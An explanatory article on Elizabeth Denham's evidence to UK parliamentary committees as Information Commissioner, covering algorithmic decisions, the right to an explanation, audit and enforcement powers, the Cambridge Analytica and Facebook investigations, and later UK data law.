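# Elizabeth Denham's evidence to the UK Parliament on algorithms, disinformation and AI

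## Denham's office, the committees and the law she worked under

Elizabeth Denham was the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner from 2016 to 2021. She headed the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. In those years committees of both Houses of Parliament questioned her about algorithms that make decisions about people, the use of personal data to target voters, Facebook, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data without their informed consent.

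Her requests were mostly practical ones. An organisation that lets a machine take an important decision about someone should be able to explain it to that person, she argued, and should open the system to a regulator. Her office should be able to go in and look, and to force an answer out of anyone who would sooner pay a fine than give one. Political campaigns should work under a code of practice with legal force. She did not ask for a new body to oversee AI. "I do not think that we need an AI regulator," she told MPs at Q298 of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018). (Q298 is the number of the question in the official transcript. Committees usually number questions straight through an inquiry, so some of the numbers below run into the thousands.)

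Denham's evidence still matters in large part because of her view on an AI regulator. If existing regulators are to share the oversight of AI, much depends on whether the data protection office has adequate law, funding and staff, because its remit overlaps with those of nearly all the others. Parliament still calls the office to give evidence. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2025) records a session that October on the commissioner's work.

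Denham came from Canada, where she had regulated information rights for a dozen years. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport International Grand Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018), a visiting Canadian MP reminded her that she had opened an early investigation of Facebook there, for an office that could not order the company to change. A Commons committee with a potential veto over her appointment as UK Information Commissioner questioned her for an hour and a quarter before confirming her. Privacy Laws & Business wrote in *Elizabeth Denham confirmed as the UK's next Information Commissioner* that it knew of no earlier case of a country appointing an information commissioner from abroad.

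### What the ICO covers and who pays for it

Most British regulators oversee a particular industry, such as financial services (the Financial Conduct Authority), broadcasting and telecoms (Ofcom) or energy (Ofgem). The ICO covers every industry but regulates only how they handle information about people. Denham called this a "horizontal" role at Q113 of the Select Committee on Communications' *The internet* (2018), and said her office enforced 11 pieces of legislation against anyone from the greengrocer to Google.

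The ICO can oversee an algorithm only where personal data is involved. Software that predicts turbine failures from vibration readings is outside its remit, unless the operator adds the work records of named engineers. Even where personal data is involved, the office can deal with only some of the questions that people want answered. Denham told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee at Q297 that data protection and data ethics overlap like the circles of a Venn diagram. She could judge whether a system treated a person or group fairly, but a public debate about what the health service should do with its patients' records was a job for somebody else.

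Denham's investigation of political campaigns covered the use of personal data to target messages at voters. It did not directly cover bots or fake news, and campaign funding was the Electoral Commission's responsibility. An MP asked whether she could find out what people were saying inside closed Facebook groups. She replied that she could compel Facebook to hand over information about possible data protection breaches, but that "we are not the Ministry of Truth" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Disinformation, *The Work of the Information Commissioner's Office*, 2019, Q20).

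Organisations that handle personal data pay for most of this through fees to the ICO. The law calls them data controllers, meaning that they decide why and how to use the data. Andrew Elliot, the civil servant in charge of the Data Protection Bill, said at Q358 of the January 2018 hearing that the bill would set three tiers of fee, based on an organisation's size and the sort of data it processes. By September 2018 Denham could report a budget 58% larger than the year before. The government had also let her raise salaries from January 2018, which she needed to do because the office had at one point lost a quarter of its expert staff to employers who paid more.

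The workload grew at least as fast. Complaints and enquiries doubled in the first three months of the new law, although her office had expected a rise of 30% or 50%. Paul Arnold, the deputy chief executive, said the ICO had grown by about 85% since 2017, to just over 750 full-time posts (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation, *Online harms and the ethics of data*, 2021, Q265). Fees of this kind rise with the number and size of the organisations that pay them, not with the difficulty of cases, and a case against Facebook is very hard. In January 2018 an MP asked Denham whether her problem was "less about a power and more a resource question", and she said yes (Q314), but six weeks later she was asking for a power as well.

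### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that inquires into a subject and makes recommendations. Most Commons select committees shadow a government department. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee, which published the interim report *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018), examines the spending, administration and policy of its department and the public bodies attached to it. The ICO was one of those bodies, so the MPs who consulted Denham as an expert also scrutinised her office.

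A committee can invite written submissions, question witnesses in public, and order people to attend or produce papers. It cannot change the law or fine anyone, and the government can reject its recommendations. People do not always obey its orders. UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* lists a special report on Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, for failing to answer an order, and another on a Mr Kramer for failing to comply with one. It also lists five letters sent to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, between October 2017 and November 2018, but he never appeared before the committee. The committee did publish documents that it had ordered from Six4Three, an app developer.

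A parliamentary inquiry produces several kinds of document, which carry different authority. In the algorithms inquiry, the ICO sent in written evidence, and in January 2018 MPs questioned Denham in person, partly about phrases in that submission, such as its call for "auditability" (Q327). The committee then drew its own conclusions in a report, and the government replied. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry* dates the report to 23 May 2018 and the reply to 10 September. A recommendation in a committee's report is the committee's, even where the idea was Denham's, and it becomes policy only if ministers take it up. The algorithms report came out two days before the new data protection law took effect, too late to amend it.

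The disinformation inquiry published an interim report in July 2018, which received a reply that October, and a final report in February 2019, which received a reply that May.

Before the House of Lords AI committee heard Denham in October 2017, it announced its likely questions, including whether to restrict black-box algorithms in finance, health, law and the military (UK Parliament, *Who should own your data?*, 2017). The chairman opened by explaining that the session was public, that a verbatim transcript would follow, and that witnesses could correct errors in it and send further written evidence to clarify or add to what they said (Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*). Denham often sent further evidence, so an answer that looks thin in a transcript may be completed in a letter. In April 2020, for example, the ICO (2020) wrote to answer points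 that peers had raised with her a month before.

In 2018 the committees did not test Denham's evidence very hard. She was a regulator asking for powers, and most of the people questioning her wanted her to have them. In January, Vicky Ford told her, "I could listen to you all day" (Q351). In March, according to the UK Parliament transcript of her first hearing before the DCMS Committee, Paul Farrelly said he would find it difficult to publish a report without her findings (Q922). The sharper questions came later. In January 2021 Kevin Brennan asked why the final report on Cambridge Analytica that her office had promised in April 2019 had turned into a letter (Q241).

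### Five legal terms

Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable living person, such as an email address. Denham's office found that staff of Leave.EU, a campaign in the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, had used the email addresses of Eldon Insurance customers to send political messages. The chair read out that finding at Q3894 of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and fake news* (2018).

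A solely automated decision is one that a machine takes about a person without meaningful human involvement, as when a lender's software turns down an application and nobody looks at it. Elliot told MPs at Q357 that the person must learn that a machine took the decision, must get an explanation, and can ask for a human to reconsider. These rights apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Denham's examples at Q331 were criminal justice, loans, housing and healthcare. How much explanation the law requires was already in dispute. What counts as solely automated is also disputed. A parole board's decision doesn't count if the board reads a risk score and then makes up its own mind, though it may if the board always follows the score.

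A data protection impact assessment sets out the risks of an organisation's planned use of personal data and how the organisation will reduce them. A hospital planning to rank patients by software, for example, would record which data the system uses, how it reaches a result and what could go wrong for the patient. Denham said at Q305 that organisations building systems with high-risk or sensitive data "have to come to us" with the assessment. That was too broad, because the law requires an organisation to consult the ICO beforehand only if a high risk would remain after it has done what it can to reduce it. About half an hour later, Elliot gave an account closer to the law, limiting the duty to cases where the assessment itself identifies a particularly high risk.

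An information notice is a formal demand that an organisation answer questions or hand over information. While investigating the referendum campaigns, the ICO served one on the UK Independence Party (UKIP). UKIP challenged it before a tribunal, as any recipient may.

An assessment notice goes further and lets the ICO carry out a compulsory audit. James Dipple-Johnstone, Denham's deputy, described the procedure at Q3922 of the November 2018 hearing, when Eldon was next in line for an audit. His staff list in the notice the systems they want to examine and the employees they want to question. They arrive a day or a week later, inspect the systems on site, interview people and copy what they need. Then they compare it with what they have from other sources. This lets the regulator check for herself instead of depending on what the organisation chooses to write down in response to an information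 notice.

### The change of law in May 2018

Denham worked under the Data Protection Act 1998 for nearly two years, until the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 replaced it on 25 May 2018. Elliot called the two "interlocked". The regulation contains the general rules, and the Act adapts them to the United Kingdom and adds separate rules for the police and the intelligence agencies.

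The date falls in the middle of Denham's evidence and affects how to read it. At the first three hearings of the main series, she described a law that nobody had yet used and commented on a bill that Parliament could still amend. The Commons had debated the bill's second reading the night before she appeared on 6 March 2018. From September 2018, she reported on powers she held.

However, the old Act still applied to what organisations had done before 25 May 2018, which includes most of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook learned from press coverage in December 2015 that GSR, an app developer's company, had passed on users' data. The ICO found out in early 2018, also from the press. Facebook had not broken any reporting rule, because there was none until 25 May 2018. The old limit on fines also applied, because the conduct took place before that date.

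The GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule also limited the ICO's authority, because a company with its European base in another member state answers mainly to the regulator there. WhatsApp's base was in Ireland, and Denham told MPs in 2021 (Q260) that her Irish colleague had been responsible for regulating it until 1 January that year, when Britain's transition out of the EU ended.

### Her appearances, 2017 to 2021

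Dresner, in *Elizabeth Denham’s finale on the Freedom of Information Act*, counts 31 appearances by Denham before Parliament, the last on 25 November 2021. Her term ended the following week, as Dunton (2021) reported in *Ministers need to ‘walk the talk on transparency’, says information commissioner*.

Denham gave most of her evidence on algorithms, voters' data and the platforms in seven hearings between October 2017 and April 2019. Before those, she spoke about the forthcoming European law in a session recorded in the Select Committee on the European Union's *The EU Data Protection Package* (2017). Of the later sessions, UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2019) comes from an inquiry into immersive and addictive technologies, and the Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2020) heard her on democracy and digital technologies. The January 2021 session dealt partly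 with her letter of 2 October 2020 on the political data investigation, which is in the publication list of UK Parliament's *Online harms and the ethics of data*. The last session, the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The Cabinet Office Freedom of Information Clearing House* (2021), concerned freedom of information, the other half of her job. When peers returned to AI in the Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), the ICO's witness was Simon McDougall, a deputy commissioner, rather than Denham.

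| Date | Committee | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | Lords Select Committee on the European Union, Home Affairs Sub-Committee | The EU data protection package | Q22–41 |
| 31 October 2017 | Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Ownership and use of the data behind AI | Q55–64 |
| 23 January 2018 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Algorithms in decision-making | Q294–351 |
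| 6 March 2018 | Commons DCMS Committee | Fake news; the investigation of political data analytics | from Q895 |
| 11 September 2018 | Lords Select Committee on Communications | Regulation of the internet | Q113–121 |
| 6 November 2018 | House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee | Disinformation; her report on data and politics | from Q3894 |
| 27 November 2018 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport International Grand Committee | Disinformation, with legislators from abroad | from Q4274 |
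| 23 April 2019 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Disinformation | The work of the ICO | Q1–60 |
| 2 July 2019 | Commons DCMS Committee | Immersive and addictive technologies | |
| 16 March 2020 | Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies | Democracy and digital technologies | Q289–296 |
| 26 January 2021 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation | Online harms and the ethics of data | Q236–354 |
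| 25 November 2021 | House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee | Freedom of information at the Cabinet Office | Q61–138 |

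## Her evidence on AI and algorithmic decisions

Denham's office, the ICO, set out its views on AI in *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a written submission sent to the Lords committee of that name on 6 September 2017. She defended those views in person before the Lords on 31 October and before the Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2018. Her office argued that AI that uses personal data is a form of automated processing, which British law had dealt with since 1984. It also argued that the new European rules would go a long way towards dealing with the particular risks of AI.

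The office worried most about mistrust. Its 2016 research found that only one in four adults trusted businesses with their personal information. People who suspected that a computer had treated them unfairly had no obvious way to check.

### Layers of transparency

In January 2018 Neil O'Brien, a Conservative MP, asked Denham whether full transparency meant publishing a machine-learning system's training data. She answered at Q307 of the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that transparency should come in layers. Someone who faces a significant decision by a machine needs an explanation they can understand and use to challenge the decision. A regulator may need to "look under the hood" at the training data, the factors programmed into the system, the question it was trained to answer, and the code. Publishing all of this would not make the decision clearer to the person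 it affected.

Her office had explained in its submission that only a few experts can follow the mathematics, so most people would find it very hard to show that a decision was unwarranted. The office thought it more realistic to tell people about the possible outcomes, and expected that many would need "some form of expert mediation" to use their rights at all. It didn't think consent would solve the problem either, because consent is valid only if it is informed, and many people do not know what AI is. A company that relied on consent might also have to run a second service without AI for everyone who refused.

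So the scheme relies heavily on the regulator. O'Brien asked whether an unhappy complainant could take the training data to their own experts. Denham said it depended on context and commercial sensitivity, and that the case for publication was stronger in the public sector. When he asked what factors she would weigh, she said she would have to explain her conclusion well enough for the complainant to follow it, since a court could review it. She gave no test for releasing the data (Q308–309).

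### A refused loan

The submission illustrates how this would work with an example in which a credit reference agency's software recommends that a lender turn down an application, and the applicant thinks the result is unfair.

The applicant should learn that a machine took the decision, and should receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The ICO asked what meaningful information about AI would look like. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute who gave evidence alongside Denham in the Lords, suggested that the lender could tell the applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000 (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017, Q60). The applicant can then correct the figure if it is wrong, or apply again after a pay rise, and nobody has to explain the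 algorithm's internal workings. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

The applicant can also demand that a person at the agency look at the factors again. The ICO called this a "human defence" and admitted that the outcome might be the same. It also doubted whether companies that automate very large numbers of decisions could offer everyone a human review. It received very few complaints about automated decisions, which it took to mean either that organisations were behaving well or that people did not know a machine had made the decision.

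The regulator could inspect the lender's training data and find problems that an explanation of one refusal would not reveal. For example, if the lender has had few customers from the applicant's community, its software has little data on that group and may turn away good borrowers.

In the example, the agency only made a recommendation, so it could argue that it had taken no decision and owed the applicant nothing. The EU's Court of Justice closed this legal gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. British courts may take account of the ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

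### What an auditor would look at

Denham said her staff would begin an audit by asking for the data protection impact assessment. They would want to know why the organisation believed its training data were fair and representative of the population (Q303).

She had recently dealt with a case in which there was no such document. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of kidney injury, though the app did not use AI. In July 2017 Denham found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. She told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at Q60 that the trust had not consulted her office, which the old law did not require. If it had, she would have looked at the contract and asked why the trust had not anonymised the records. She made the trust sign an undertaking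 to put matters right, and hoped that other hospitals would learn from the case. She still thought the law unsatisfactory because, as she told MPs at Q329, it was clear about using records to treat a patient but much less clear about the testing that comes between research and treatment.

The submission ends with seven steps for any organisation that plans to use AI on personal data:

1. Decide what the system is for, and why AI is a necessary and proportionate way to do it.
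2. Specify which data go in, and limit how far the system may change its own rules as it learns.
3. Test it, ideally on synthetic data, and otherwise on a small sample of real data.
4. Before it goes live, work out how to tell the public about it, including the fact that a machine takes decisions.
5. Audit it regularly, to check that it uses the right data in the way its designers intended.
6. Review the outcomes from time to time, and modify or replace the system if it no longer meets its objectives.
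7. Set up a way to handle complaints, including a means for a person to take the decision again.

None of these steps involves comparing the system's errors across groups. Software that detects benefit fraud could use the right data and catch plenty of fraud but still accuse honest claimants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. The submission mentions gender and ethnicity elsewhere, and Denham's question about representative data might reveal the problem, but an organisation that followed only the list could miss it.

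Step 5 also depends on somebody knowing how to audit an algorithm. "We have not conducted such an audit before," Denham said at Q301, and she expected to need academics, technology companies and staff on secondment. When Bill Grant asked what her office meant by "auditability", she said she understood from experts that designers had to build in a way for somebody to take a look. She referred him to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for more (Q327).

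The audit Denham could describe in detail was of the organisation. She would look for a board that discussed data protection risks, a data protection officer who could reach that board, recent staff training, and engineers who could say what question their system was meant to answer (Q319–321). These are sensible things to check, but a company could have all of them and still run a biased model.

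The ICO did acquire some of the skill it had lacked. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations.

Under the scheme Denham described, an industry would write a code of conduct, its own regulator and the ICO would approve it, and the ICO or an accredited third party would certify systems that met it. She did not expect the ICO to inspect everything. She said each sector needed its own code and suggested starting with financial services. Norman Lamb, who chaired the Commons committee, asked whether a bank would need the certificate before it could use an algorithm. "Should get certification," she replied (Q325), adding that the best companies would seek it. The weakness of a voluntary certificate is that the companies that most need checking can go without one. A certificate also goes out of date when a system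 keeps learning, and Denham agreed that such systems need continual review. In August 2021 the ICO approved its first certification schemes, which covered the disposal of old IT equipment, age checks and children's online services.

She and Wachter disagreed on whether the public should see impact assessments. Wachter told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that organisations should publish them, as European regulators recommended, so that people could judge the risk before handing over their data (Q60). Denham told MPs that the law did not require publication and that she was "not promoting the need to publish", because the assessments would contain companies' commercial secrets (Q304).

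Her reason is fair for a company with a new product, but a summary would address most of it, and it hardly applies to a police force or a council. Wachter's reason also has a problem, because few people would read the documents, if privacy policies are any guide. Denham said that even her expert staff clicked "agree". The better argument for publication is that journalists and researchers would read the documents and could find problems that a busy regulator had missed.

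### Is there a right to an explanation?

O'Brien asked Denham whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. She said it did, "in certain cases", and that it would be part of British law from May (Q311–312). Wachter had argued the opposite in a 2017 paper with Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, and repeated it to the same MPs ten weeks before Denham appeared.

Wachter based her case on the text of the GDPR. Article 22 lets people contest a solely automated decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, which is guidance without legal force. The negotiators had considered putting it in the binding text but left it out. She told the Science and Technology Committee at Q56 that people do have a right to ask about the "logic involved", but that a similar right in the older law had not helped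 them much. Courts in Austria and Germany had given people little information about their credit scores, because the companies could plead trade secrets. She doubted that a right to contest a decision would help someone much if they did not know what they were contesting.

Under the law as it stood in 2018, Wachter had the better argument. Denham's own office had been more careful in its submission, where it promised information about the logic. That could mean a general account of how the software scores people, without an explanation of why it turned down a particular applicant. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also sided with Wachter in its report that May, describing the GDPR's provisions on explanation as non-binding.

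Later case law has been more favourable to Denham's view. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles the person to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome, which is Wachter's counterfactual. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The result is close to Denham's layers. The ruling came seven years after she told MPs that the right already existed, and British courts do not have to follow this one either.

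At Q317, Lamb put it to Denham that a legal right is of little use if nobody can explain the system. She replied that companies had told her "super-AI" was too hard to explain. She meant neural networks, which learn from examples and whose workings are hard to put into words, rather than machines that surpass people. She contrasted neural networks with "narrow AI", which she thought easier to explain, although in normal usage a neural network that only scores loan applications is narrow AI too. Other experts had told her that explanation was an engineering problem that could be solved, and she chose to believe them. Until somebody solved it, she said, opaque systems that used sensitive data to make decisions about people's lives would not comply with the law. Her office's submission had been less absolute, since it noted exemptions for law enforcement and trade secrets.

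### The case against an AI regulator

Denham opposed a separate AI regulator because she thought it would "confuse the landscape" (Q298). Companies would face two sets of permissions and would not know whose decision counted. She proposed that the existing regulators agree on common principles, with help from government, and that each sector turn them into standards. The underlying point, which her office had made in its submission, was that the law should focus on the purpose and effects of AI rather than on the technology.

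Other witnesses saw gaps in this arrangement. Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University who studies algorithms, told the Science and Technology Committee that people had nowhere obvious to seek redress when several algorithms interacted, and she wanted an independent body with expertise from several disciplines (Q42–43). Wachter raised a more serious objection (Q61). An employer's software may judge a job applicant by a profile built from other people's records or from anonymised data. Data protection law gives the applicant few rights over that data, so a regulator of personal data may have little power over the part of the system that causes the harm.

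Denham wanted an advisory body on data ethics to address such gaps. It would look out for problems that fell outside every regulator's remit, lead the public debate about patients' records, which she did not see as her job, and recommend changes in the law. She said it should be "a deliberative body, not an adjudicative body" (Q302). She had been less strict about this in October, when she told the Lords that the new body could help to certify companies' internal ethics groups. The minister, Margot James, seemed to expect a more powerful body, telling MPs later in the January session that once such bodies were independent, government departments would have to "defer to their rulings" (Q364).

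Denham got the weaker version when the government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 as an advisory body inside a department. James had said it would have a basis in statute within about two years, but it never got one. In 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

### What the committees and the government did

In its April 2018 report, the Lords committee agreed with Denham that existing regulators should regulate AI and that a general AI law would be inappropriate at that stage. It was stricter than she was about explanation, saying that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions.

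The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up several of her ideas in May, including audits, certification and sector codes, and asked the new centre to decide which mattered most. It disagreed with her on impact assessments and wanted the ICO to encourage their publication, in summary if necessary. It asked the ICO to find out how well each sector regulator oversaw algorithms, and whether the ICO needed more powers to fill in for regulators that did not see the work as a priority. It also worried about humans who rubber-stamp a machine's decision.

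The government had no plans for a legally binding right to challenge algorithmic decisions, according to Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*. The committee had also asked for a public list of the important algorithms in central government. UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list* reported that the government's reply neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

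Denham's own plans got further because they did not need legislation. In 2017 an independent review of the AI industry recommended that her office work with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI, and the two published guidance in May 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it and what the organisation did to make it fair. Organisations can choose among them to suit the case. The guidance has no legal force of its own. Denham also told MPs in 2018 that her office was looking at bringing regulators together to talk about AI (Q300). In July 2020 the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year.

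### The rules in late 2026

Britain still relies mainly on its existing regulators to oversee AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked them to apply five common principles in their own sectors, which is close to what Denham described.

The GDPR as Denham knew it let an organisation leave a significant decision entirely to a machine only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or the law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely removes that restriction, except where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer that wants software to reject job applicants, for example, can now usually rely on its own legitimate interests. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them argue their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. This duty to tell people is wider than the one in the 2018 Act,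 which the Commons committee criticised for covering only decisions that the law required or authorised.

The same Act turns the ICO into a commission (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The EU has kept its restriction, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links to an €825 million fine on Uber.

Organisations are still waiting for the ICO to explain how it will interpret the new British rules. Its report on AI in advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026), lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, 17 months after the Act became law. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on the same subjects. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO has been collecting evidence on AI agents for the code, including how companies log what agents do and who is legally responsible for the data they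 handle.

The ICO has meanwhile applied existing law. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reported in October that ten of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had improved their practices after the ICO examined them. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, writes that some of the changes are so far only promises. The companies are to explain more clearly how they train models on personal information. Nobody has settled how a person can get their details removed from a model already trained on them.

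Individual complaints are a weaker point. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June critics threatened the office with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. They called its new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin". If they are right, this seriously damages Denham's scheme, because a borrower who is refused a loan and cannot inspect the software depends on the regulator to do it.

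## Her case for stronger powers to inspect and compel

Denham's requests for new powers came out of one long investigation, begun in May 2017, into how parties and campaigns used personal data to target voters. As people avoided answering her questions, she went back to Parliament to ask for powers to compel them. At a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing in January 2018, she still thought she lacked staff and expertise more than powers, but she said some campaigns in the EU referendum were already refusing to share information with her (Q338–339).

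### Paying a fine instead of answering

By 6 March 2018 about ten people in her office were working on the investigation full time. It covered more than 30 organisations, including Facebook, Twitter, Google and Cambridge Analytica. She had served seven information notices and expected to serve about five more that week, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Fake News* (2018) (Q895–896).

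An organisation that did not challenge its information notice had to answer in full. If Denham later found that it had left something out, she could seek a penalty. She preferred a notice to an informal request even when a company had promised to co-operate, because a formal demand made it clear what she wanted. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee, objected that she was still asking organisations to pass her information instead of looking for herself (Q900).

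A company could also refuse to answer and accept the penalty. The largest fine Denham could impose was £500,000. She had fined the telecoms company TalkTalk £400,000 over a cyber-attack, which Giles Watling, a Conservative MP, thought was "back-pocket money" for a firm of that size. Denham told Collins that "people should not be able to buy themselves out of compliance" (Q901), and she wanted a way to enforce the notice itself.

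Denham could already enter an organisation's premises. She could demand access, which was, in her words, "like a warrant with notice", because the organisation knew that her staff were coming to look at its computers. If it refused, she could ask a judge for a warrant. If a warning would defeat the purpose, she could ask for the warrant straight away and arrive unannounced.

Denham sent Cambridge Analytica a demand for access the day after the hearing. When the company missed the deadline, she went to the High Court, and her officers entered its London offices on the night of 23 March, 16 days after the demand. Facebook's contractors had arrived before them to check whether the company still held Facebook data, and Denham had to ask Facebook to withdraw them. The delay gave anyone at Cambridge Analytica who wanted to destroy records two weeks to do so, though she told the House of Commons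 Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that November that she had no evidence of anybody removing or deleting data at that time (Q3959).

Denham also told Watling that she could not carry out a compulsory audit (Q907). That was true of companies and political parties, but the 1998 Act did let her audit government departments and NHS bodies without their consent. Unlike a search under a warrant, an audit does not require a judge's permission.

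### What Parliament gave her

When Denham gave evidence in March, the Data Protection Bill already provided for wider audits and much larger fines, but it had no way to enforce an information notice through the courts. Ministers added one on 9 May, nine weeks after she raised the problem with Collins. Margot James, the minister, told the Commons that organisations tempted to pay a fine instead of handing over information would now risk being in contempt of court (Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords]* (2018)). In the same speech, James credited the commissioner's experience with Cambridge Analytica for the change. Press coverage may also have helped, as the company had been front-page news for much of those nine weeks.

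| Tool | Under the 1998 Act | Under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Questions to an organisation that controlled or processed the data | Questions to anyone who may know about a suspected breach, with a 24-hour deadline in very urgent cases (section 142) |
| Information order | None | A court can order the recipient of a notice to answer (section 145) |
| Assessment notice | Compulsory audit of government departments and NHS bodies | Compulsory audit of companies and parties too, in some cases without warning (section 146) |
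| Warrant | Entry, search and seizure with a judge's permission | The same, plus material in the cloud that computers on the premises can reach (section 154 and Schedule 15) |
| Enforcement notice | An order to stop using data or to delete it | The same, within 24 hours in very urgent cases (section 149) |
| Fine | Up to £500,000 | Up to about £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher (sections 155 and 157) |
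| Destroying evidence | No specific offence | A crime to destroy, falsify or hide what a notice asks for (section 148) |

Denham thought an order to stop using data could hurt a company more than a fine, because the company might have to change or close a service. She issued one to AggregateIQ (AIQ), a Canadian firm that had placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave. AIQ had kept British email addresses from earlier work for other clients, and she ordered it to delete them. It complied, but the order probably did it little harm, since few companies depend on a list of old email addresses.

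In October 2020 Denham ordered the credit reference agency Experian to change how it used people's data for marketing. Experian appealed, and a tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023. The ICO appealed against that decision and lost the next year.

### The Facebook fine

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz app on Facebook through his company, GSR. About 300,000 people used the app. Because Facebook then also let apps collect data about users' friends, the app gathered data on up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate, including at least a million in the United Kingdom. GSR sold data on about 30 million American voters to SCL Elections, the company behind the Cambridge Analytica brand.

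In May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook for extended access to users' data. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms, but it let the app keep running until a grace period ended in May 2015. The ICO (2020) gave these details in the letter closing its investigation. When the press reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook asked the organisations involved to confirm in writing that they had deleted it. Some confirmations were unsigned, and Cambridge Analytica still held some of the data in spring 2018. Denham told MPs that this weak follow-up was one reason for the fine (Q3957).

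Denham fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the most the old law allowed. Facebook's turnover in 2017 was $40.65 billion, so the new limit of 4% of turnover would have been $1.63 billion, or roughly £1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. That is about 2,500 times the old limit. Denham said the fine would have been "significantly higher" under the new law, but she did not know whether it would have been 2% or 4% (Q3995).

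Her later fines suggest some caution about that figure. In 2019 she announced that she intended to fine British Airways £183 million under the new law for a data breach, but the final fine, in October 2020, was £20 million.

Facebook appealed, arguing that the ICO had found no evidence that Kogan passed British users' data to Cambridge Analytica, so the fine no longer had much to do with the scandal that prompted it. Facebook was right about the evidence, since the data Kogan shared with Cambridge Analytica was about American voters. But the law also covers how an organisation collects data and keeps it safe. Denham complained that the British data had been "gathered and held illegally" and that someone could have used it in another campaign (Q3963–3964).

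The two sides settled in October 2019, so no court decided the point. Facebook paid the full £500,000 without admitting liability, and part of the agreement is secret. In January 2021 Kevin Brennan asked Denham whether Facebook had contacted her about completing its own audit of Cambridge Analytica's servers, which Mark Zuckerberg had promised the US Senate. She told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation that she could answer only in private because of the agreement (Q247–248).

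### Eldon Insurance and Leave.EU

Arron Banks, the businessman behind both Leave.EU and Eldon Insurance, had told the committee that the two were entirely separate. Denham's staff found that someone working for one could select the other's mailing list. After the referendum, Leave.EU sent its supporters 1,069,852 emails containing a discount offer for GoSkippy, Eldon's insurance brand. In a separate incident, Eldon's customers were mistakenly sent a Leave.EU newsletter. Eldon said it had reported the mistake to the ICO, but the ICO had no record of the report (Q3921).

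In November 2018 Denham proposed to fine each organisation £60,000. Paul Farrelly pointed out that Banks might have made more than that by selling insurance to Brexit supporters (Q3905). Denham replied that she had to be consistent with earlier fines under the rules on marketing emails, which are separate from data protection law. The 2018 Act left the limit on those fines at £500,000, where it stayed until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised it to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, as the ICO's *One year on* (2026) explains.

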